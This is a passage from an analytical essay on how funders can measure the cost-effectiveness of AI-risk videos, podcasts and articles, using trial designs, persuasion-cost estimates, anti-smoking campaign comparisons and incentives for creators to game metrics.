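Small changes in a question can affect the answers more than either campaign. In the June survey, 57% of voters preferred a ban on local data centres when the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative included safety requirements.

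A randomised comparison group avoids most of these problems because it sees the same news and opposing ads. But if opponents notice a regional campaign and respond only where it runs, the trial measures the combined effect of the campaign and the response. News can also change how well a film works, so a result from May might not have held in August.

### A trial that a channel could afford

A channel could find out what a 20-minute film does to newcomers by paying people to watch it:

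1. Recruit adults from a survey panel and ask about several public issues, with AI as only one of them.
2. A week later, randomly assign half to the AI film and half to an equally long film on an unrelated subject. Pay both groups the same and quiz both on what they saw.
3. Survey everyone three days later and again after a month. Present each survey as a separate study so that fewer people guess its purpose.
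4. Compare everyone assigned to each film, including those who stopped watching.

The calculation below gives the sample size needed to detect a 5-point effect after a month. The viewing and dropout rates are assumptions that a small pilot could check.

| Adjustment | People per group |
|---|---|
| Everyone watches and replies | 1,570 |
| Only 85% watch (divide by 0.85²) | 2,170 |
| Earlier answers predict later ones, with a correlation of 0.7 (multiply by 1 − 0.7²) | 1,110 |
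| A quarter drop out within a month (divide by 0.75) | 1,480 |

The first survey saves money because researchers can use it to subtract much of the variation between people that is unrelated to the film. With 3,000 participants each paid $12 an hour for 40 minutes, plus a panel fee of a third of that pay, the trial costs about $32,000. That is a fifth of what the *AI 2027* film cost, but more than many small creators could pay. Four channels could share one comparison group of 1,500 people and each test a film for a total of $80,000, or $20,000 per channel.

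Five points after a month is an optimistic target. Short persuasive clips have moved opinions by about 7.5 to 12.5 points at first, and if only a quarter of that lasts, the trial will probably not detect it. Detecting 2.5 points would take four times as many people as detecting five. The survey after three days is more likely to detect an effect, and questions about what people learned may still show one after a month.

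To make the result more relevant to its real audience, the channel could also show participants six thumbnails before assigning the films and ask which video they would click. The effect on people who pick the AI film is a better guide to what happens on YouTube, and the effect on the rest is a better guide to what advertising could achieve. If only a fifth pick it, that group will have about 300 people for each film, enough to detect only effects of roughly 11 points or more. A channel that cares most about its usual viewers should therefore recruit more people who pick the film.

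## From exposure to cost-effectiveness

A trial like this would give a funder two numbers that YouTube can't supply: how far a film shifts its viewers' opinions, and how much of the shift remains a month later. The funder could then calculate what each lasting change of opinion cost:

cost per lasting attitude change = cost ÷ (unique people × counterfactual shift × persistence)

Suppose a $20,000 film reaches 100,000 people, and support for AI regulation rises 4 percentage points more among them than in a comparison group. If a quarter of that difference remains after a month, the film has gained 100,000 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 1,000 supporters, at $20 each. The 1,000 is net of any viewers who turned against regulation.

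### The *AI 2027* film under three sets of assumptions

Nobody has run such a trial on the 80,000 Hours film, so the table relies on assumptions. "Lasting" means after one month, and the cost is $160,000 throughout.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique people | 4 million | 6 million | 8 million |
| Shift in opinion | 1 point | 4 points | 10 points |
| Share remaining after a month | 10% | 30% | 50% |
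| Lasting changes | 4,000 | 72,000 | 400,000 |
| Cost per minute watched | 0.2 cents | 0.2 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Cost per person | 4 cents | 2.7 cents | 2 cents |
| Cost per lasting change | $40 | $2.22 | $0.40 |

If these audiences account for the film's 8.9 million views, each person played it between 1.1 and 2.2 times on average. The high shift is roughly the one short clips produced among paid participants. The low shift allows for people at home who half-watch or leave after a minute. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not mobilised people for long, which is a reason to take the low column seriously.

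The cost per person differs by only a factor of 2 between the columns, but the cost per lasting change differs by a factor of 100. The shift accounts for a factor of 10, persistence for 5 and reach for 2. A randomised trial would therefore narrow the range far more than a better count of viewers would.

### A short clip against a long podcast

The choice of unit matters even more when the formats differ. Suppose a funder can spend $10,000 on either of two invented projects:

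- **Clips:** two million plays of 15 seconds each, reaching one million people. They shift opinion by 0.5 points, and 20% of that lasts.
- **Podcast:** 50,000 plays of 30 minutes each, reaching 25,000 people. It shifts opinion by 5 points, and 40% of that lasts.

In quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM), the clips have a total weight of 0.4 and the podcast has a weight of 3. One in 10,000 clip viewers and one in 100 podcast listeners email a politician. But 70% of the listeners who email would have done so anyway, compared with 10% of the clip viewers who email.

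| What $10,000 buys | Clips | Podcast | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays | 2,000,000 | 50,000 | Clips, by 40 times |
| Minutes watched | 500,000 | 1,500,000 | Podcast, by 3 times |
| QAVM | 200,000 | 4,500,000 | Podcast, by 22 times |
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 25,000 | Clips, by 40 times |
| Lasting changes | 1,000 | 500 | Clips, by 2 times |
| Emails sent | 100 | 250 | Podcast, by 2.5 times |
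| Emails caused | 90 | 75 | Clips, by 1.2 times |

Some of these leads are fragile. The clips would draw level on minutes if the average play lasted 45 seconds, not much longer than the 36 seconds that Trazzi's clips seem to average. They would lose their lead in lasting changes if they shifted opinion by less than 0.25 points, or if less than 10% of the shift lasted. Detecting a shift of 0.25 points would take a trial with about 628,000 people in each group, so the order of the two projects could depend on an effect that no creator can afford to measure.

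The ranking also depends on how much weight each audience gets. The two projects tie on lasting changes if a podcast listener counts twice as much as a clip viewer. Abramovitch gave TikTok audiences a weight of 2 and technical podcast audiences a weight of 6, and that threefold ratio would put the podcast 50% ahead.

### The Observatory's 1.8 million conversions

Otto Barten, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, estimates that the organization has changed about 1.8 million minds, based on an average lasting conversion rate of 22%. As in the Georgiadis study, people count as converted if they add AI to their list of likely causes of extinction or move it up the list.

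At 0.22 lasting conversions per reader, 1.8 million conversions imply an audience of 8.2 million people. At Barten's figures of 57 to 123 seconds per article and 254 minutes per dollar, each reader costs 0.4 to 0.8 cents and each lasting conversion 1.7 to 3.7 cents. The Observatory's appeal to funders implies a similar cost. In it, Barten estimated that $35,000 would pay for about two leading media pieces and ten supporting ones. The group had by then published four articles in *TIME* and around 20 other items in two years, which at that rate would have cost about $70,000, or 3.9 cents per conversion. In the middle case above, the *AI 2027* film costs 57 times as much per conversion.

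The 22% is the weakest part of the estimate. In his appeal, Barten gave conversion rates of 34% to 50%, "of which about half remains over time". The half comes from earlier research cited in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, not from the Observatory's own measurements. The Observatory's April 2023 follow-up with seven groups of 50 Americans, *AI X-risk in the News*, covers only immediate effects.

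Multiplying a survey panel's conversion rate by an outlet's circulation also assumes that the panel resembles the outlet's audience. In the follow-up, an item from *The Economist* converted 52% of participants and two from Fox News converted about 30%. A commenter on the first study warned that the panel leaned heavily Democratic, with 74% preferring Biden to Trump. The Fox result may therefore be weak evidence of how Fox viewers would respond.

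Some of the converts would also have learned about the risk without the Observatory. Otto Barten's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the Observatory's surveys of about 300 Americans at a time. The share who named AI unprompted rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12%, 15% and then 24%, so about 18% of those who were unaware at the start had become aware by the latest survey. Barten calls the method rough, partly because some participants don't take the questions seriously, but a rise this large is unlikely to be noise.

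The result is still respectable under more cautious assumptions. If a quarter of the 8.2 million people read the article, the net shift was 10 percentage points and half of that shift lasted, the Observatory changed about 100,000 minds for roughly 70 cents each.

### What an hour of video is worth

80,000 Hours compared an hour of video with an hour spent reading its website. Messinger thought the video hour could reasonably be valued at anywhere from a third to one three-hundredth of the reading hour. Video viewers are less likely to be in the group's target audience and probably engage less deeply, although fewer of them would have found 80,000 Hours otherwise.

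Messinger put the cost of the *AI 2027* film at 11 cents per watch hour, which works out to between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of one reading hour. The MechaHitler film, at 39 cents per watch hour, cost between $1.17 and $117. Messinger wrote that even if a watch hour is worth one three-hundredth of a reading hour, the cost was at the lower end of what 80,000 Hours accepts for its programmes. That may justify making films, but the range is too wide to help in choosing between films and another good use of money.

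The comparison also reflects 80,000 Hours' goals. An hour spent reading a careers website is valuable to a careers charity because the reader may be close to changing jobs. A group campaigning for a law might value the two kinds of hour very differently.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what it costs to gain one supporter for a policy through political advertising and through conversations with a chatbot that argues for the policy. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports nearly the same estimates from the version of the first paper published in a journal this year.

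In their first experiment, 5,198 people watched a three-minute persuasive video, talked to a chatbot or watched an unrelated video. In the persuasive video, a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the same lower college fees as state residents. The video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 points at first, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

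Chen and colleagues then allowed for the fact that people pay less attention at home. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an experimental effect would survive in unskippable YouTube advertisements. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. They used the lowest, which reduces 5 points to 0.05. At $50 per thousand showings, a price they got from campaign professionals, that gives:

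$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter

Google's own prices were much lower, at $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand. The table shows how strongly the result depends on both choices.

| Price per thousand showings | If 1% of the effect survives | If 14% survives |
|---|---|---|
| $2.70 | $5.40 | $0.39 |
| $8.10 | $16.20 | $1.16 |
| $50 | $100 | $7.14 |

The chatbot estimates had no such discount. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that led to 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including computing costs. They divided this by the full 5-point effect to get $74 per persuaded voter. Paying people $1 to chat reduced the cost to $53, and recruiting them through a survey panel reduced it to $48. At $50 per thousand showings, advertising costs less per persuaded voter than all three if at least 2.1% of its effect survives.

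Choosing 1% was defensible because field experiments often find that campaign advertising has almost no effect, and experts tend to overestimate its effect. But the $100 figure also combines the effect of a three-minute video with the price of showing an advertisement, which is usually much shorter. A second experiment used real advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds but measured only their immediate effect.

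People choose to watch a film like *AI 2027*, so the discount for it should be smaller. If its lasting effect were also only 0.05 percentage points, six million viewers would produce 3,000 lasting changes at $53 each, slightly worse than the low case.

### Quitters and life-years

For health campaigns, the calculation can continue to a final outcome, such as years of life gained. In *Cost Effectiveness of the Tips From Former Smokers® Campaign*, Shrestha, Davis and colleagues did this for the Tips anti-smoking campaign from 2012 to 2018. They estimated attempts to quit from surveys and advertising doses, subtracted people who would relapse, and calculated the years of life gained from the difference in survival between smokers and former smokers. The campaign and its evaluation cost $490 million. The last column below shows that sum divided by each result.

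| Result | Number | Campaign cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to quit | 16.4 million | $30 |
| Quits lasting six months | 1.19 million | $413 |
| Lifetime quits | 642,200 | $763 |
| Early deaths prevented | 129,100 | $3,800 |
| Life-years gained | 803,800 | $610 |

Only about one quit attempt in 14 lasted six months, so a campaign would look far cheaper if its cost were reported per attempt rather than per quitter. The CDC's *Tips Impact and Results* uses the $3,800 figure to promote the campaign.

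Cost-effectiveness also depends on whose costs and savings are counted. Smokers who tried to quit used $3.2 billion worth of medication and counselling. Adding that raises the cost of a lifetime quit from $763 to about $5,700. Then subtracting the $11 billion that Shrestha and colleagues expect the health system to save gives a net saving of $11,400 per quit. The $11 billion estimate is probably too high, because people who live longer need more health care later.

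*A Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of the First Federally Funded Antismoking Campaign* (Xu, Alexander and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the 2012 campaign alone, estimated costs of $480 per quitter and $393 per life-year. Shrestha and colleagues' figure of $610 per life-year is higher partly because they discounted future years at 3% a year and the earlier analysis did not.

These estimates are useful because doctors know roughly how many years of life a person gains by quitting. No one knows how much another 1,000 supporters of AI regulation would reduce the risk from AI. The calculation for AI risk media therefore has to stop at the cost of changing an attitude or prompting an action, and the funder must judge what that is worth.

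### What an average hides

An extra dollar can buy far less than the average dollar did. The *AI 2027* film returned 525 minutes per dollar on average, but another dollar spent promoting it on YouTube would buy about 8 minutes. A dollar spent on the second film bought 144. Cheap methods can also run out of people to reach. The survey panel that gave Chen and colleagues their lowest cost has about 110,000 active American users, enough to persuade 5,500 voters. Meta has far more users, but only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the paid-chat advertisement wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

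Advertising revenue makes the average even less informative. Over two years, The Cognitive Revolution needed $250,000 more than it earned. A grant of that amount was responsible for all of the show's minutes if the show would otherwise have closed, but for none of them if its host would have covered the gap, however well the show scored.

Suppose ten films cost $160,000 each. One does as well as *AI 2027*, two get 8 million minutes each, and seven get 50,000 views, the most that 80,000 Hours had hoped for. Together they return 65 minutes of viewing per dollar, but the typical film returns 3, and the hit accounts for 81% of all minutes watched. A funder who backs three films with these odds has a 73% chance of missing the hit, and would then probably conclude that films don't work.

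Lists of successful channels have the opposite problem, because they leave out spending on channels that failed. If ten surviving channels produced 200 million minutes for $2 million, they returned 100 minutes per dollar. Adding 15 abandoned channels that spent $1 million on 5 million minutes lowers the figure to about 68.

**Regression to the mean.** The two 80,000 Hours films allow a rough try at the statistical correction that Dickens proposed. If a typical film returns 50 minutes per dollar and the funder gives that figure the same weight as the first film's 525, the forecast for the next film is their geometric mean:

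√(525 × 50) = 162

The MechaHitler film returned 144. This is encouraging for the method, but the 50 is invented and a single film can't confirm the weighting. A channel with 40 videos needs much less correction.

**Growth.** Shapira argued that scoring Doom Debates on its early results was like judging the chipmaker Nvidia on its first year. He has a point, because a ranking that compares one channel's first year with another's tenth favours the older channel. But a small chance of success doesn't make up for every low score. Suppose a show costs $100,000 a year, yields a million minutes a year, and has a 5% chance of growing enough after its first year to reach 100 million minutes over five years. Five years of funding would return an expected 20 minutes or so per dollar, about twice its current score of 10.

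The bet improves if the funder pays for one year, and for the other four only if the show takes off. The expected cost is then $120,000, and the return is about 50 minutes per dollar. This supports Abramovitch's policy of starting with small grants, even for a funder who accepts Shapira's argument about growth. It assumes that the funder can tell within a year whether a show will take off.

### When the effect is negative

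A video's effect on opinion can be negative, which minutes and views can't show because they never fall below zero. If 6% of viewers become more supportive of regulation and 8% become less supportive, a bigger audience makes the result worse. The audience for *AI 2027* seemed to like it, and 97.3% of those who rated it clicked "like". But people who dislike a film often leave without rating it, and some of the complaints in the comments were about fear-mongering.

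Balanced material can also lower concern. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an automated summary of a survey of about 570 people, reports that when participants also saw counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimate of the risk than raised it. Without counterarguments, the average estimate rose by 1.3%. A funder who pays for higher concern would have to count a fair debate as harmful if it lowered concern, while one who pays for accurate understanding might count it as a success.

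Inaccuracy is harder to include in a cost-effectiveness estimate because the harm may come later. A commenter on Messinger's retrospective argued that the *AI 2027* film left out how much the forecast depends on its authors' judgement, and implied more agreement among experts than there was. Viewers who discover such inaccuracies may trust the next warning less, and a survey taken a month after the film would probably not detect that loss of trust.

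Sponsorship carries a similar risk. *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us* (Worrall, 2026), posted on a blog that disputes mainstream climate science, publicised an offer to the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder. An offer that a creator turns down counts as zero in every unit, but it can still give critics a story about people being paid to spread alarm. Hiding a payment increases the potential damage. If an undisclosed sponsorship gains 5,000 supporters but has a 10% chance of causing a scandal that loses 60,000, its expected effect is a net loss of 1,000 supporters. Disclosure may make the content less persuasive, but it removes most of that risk.

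### How creators adapt to a unit

Any unit becomes less reliable once money depends on it. Suppose a funder pays a cent per viewer-minute. A creator whose 10,000 viewers each watch for ten minutes earns $1,000. Stretching the video so that they stay for 30 minutes triples the payment, even if the last 20 minutes repeat the first ten. The unit can distort funding even if no creator games it, because a funder who renews only the highest scorers will gradually fill its portfolio with whatever scores well.

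| Unit | Easy way to raise it | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Shocking titles, paid promotion | Choosing between two titles for one video |
| Viewer-minutes | Padding, background listening | Comparing similar videos for similar audiences |
| QAVM | Arguing for higher weights | Making one funder's own priorities explicit |
| Unique reach | Exposures too short to matter | Introducing the subject to newcomers |
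| Lasting attitude change | Leading questions, easily persuaded participants | Choosing between formats or making large grants |
| Actions | Repeated requests to loyal supporters | Running a campaign before a vote |

Attitude change is the hardest of these to fake if someone other than the creator runs the survey. The funder should choose the question and the participants before the creator finishes the video, or the creator can tailor them to the video. For units that are easier to fake, a funder can pay based on one and check it against another. Rising minutes watched with flat unique viewers and comprehension suggest padding. Paying a fixed grant and using the numbers only to decide on renewal also weakens the incentive to inflate them, because extra views don't increase the creator's payment.

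The size of the decision should determine how much to spend on measurement. A $10,000 grant doesn't justify a $32,000 trial, so its funder will have to rely on watch time and a few questions to viewers. A funder with 50 such grants is spending $500,000, and could test four of the videos against a shared comparison group for $80,000. Choosing the four at random would prevent creators from preparing a special video for the test, and would include some of the failures that a funder picking favourites would leave out.
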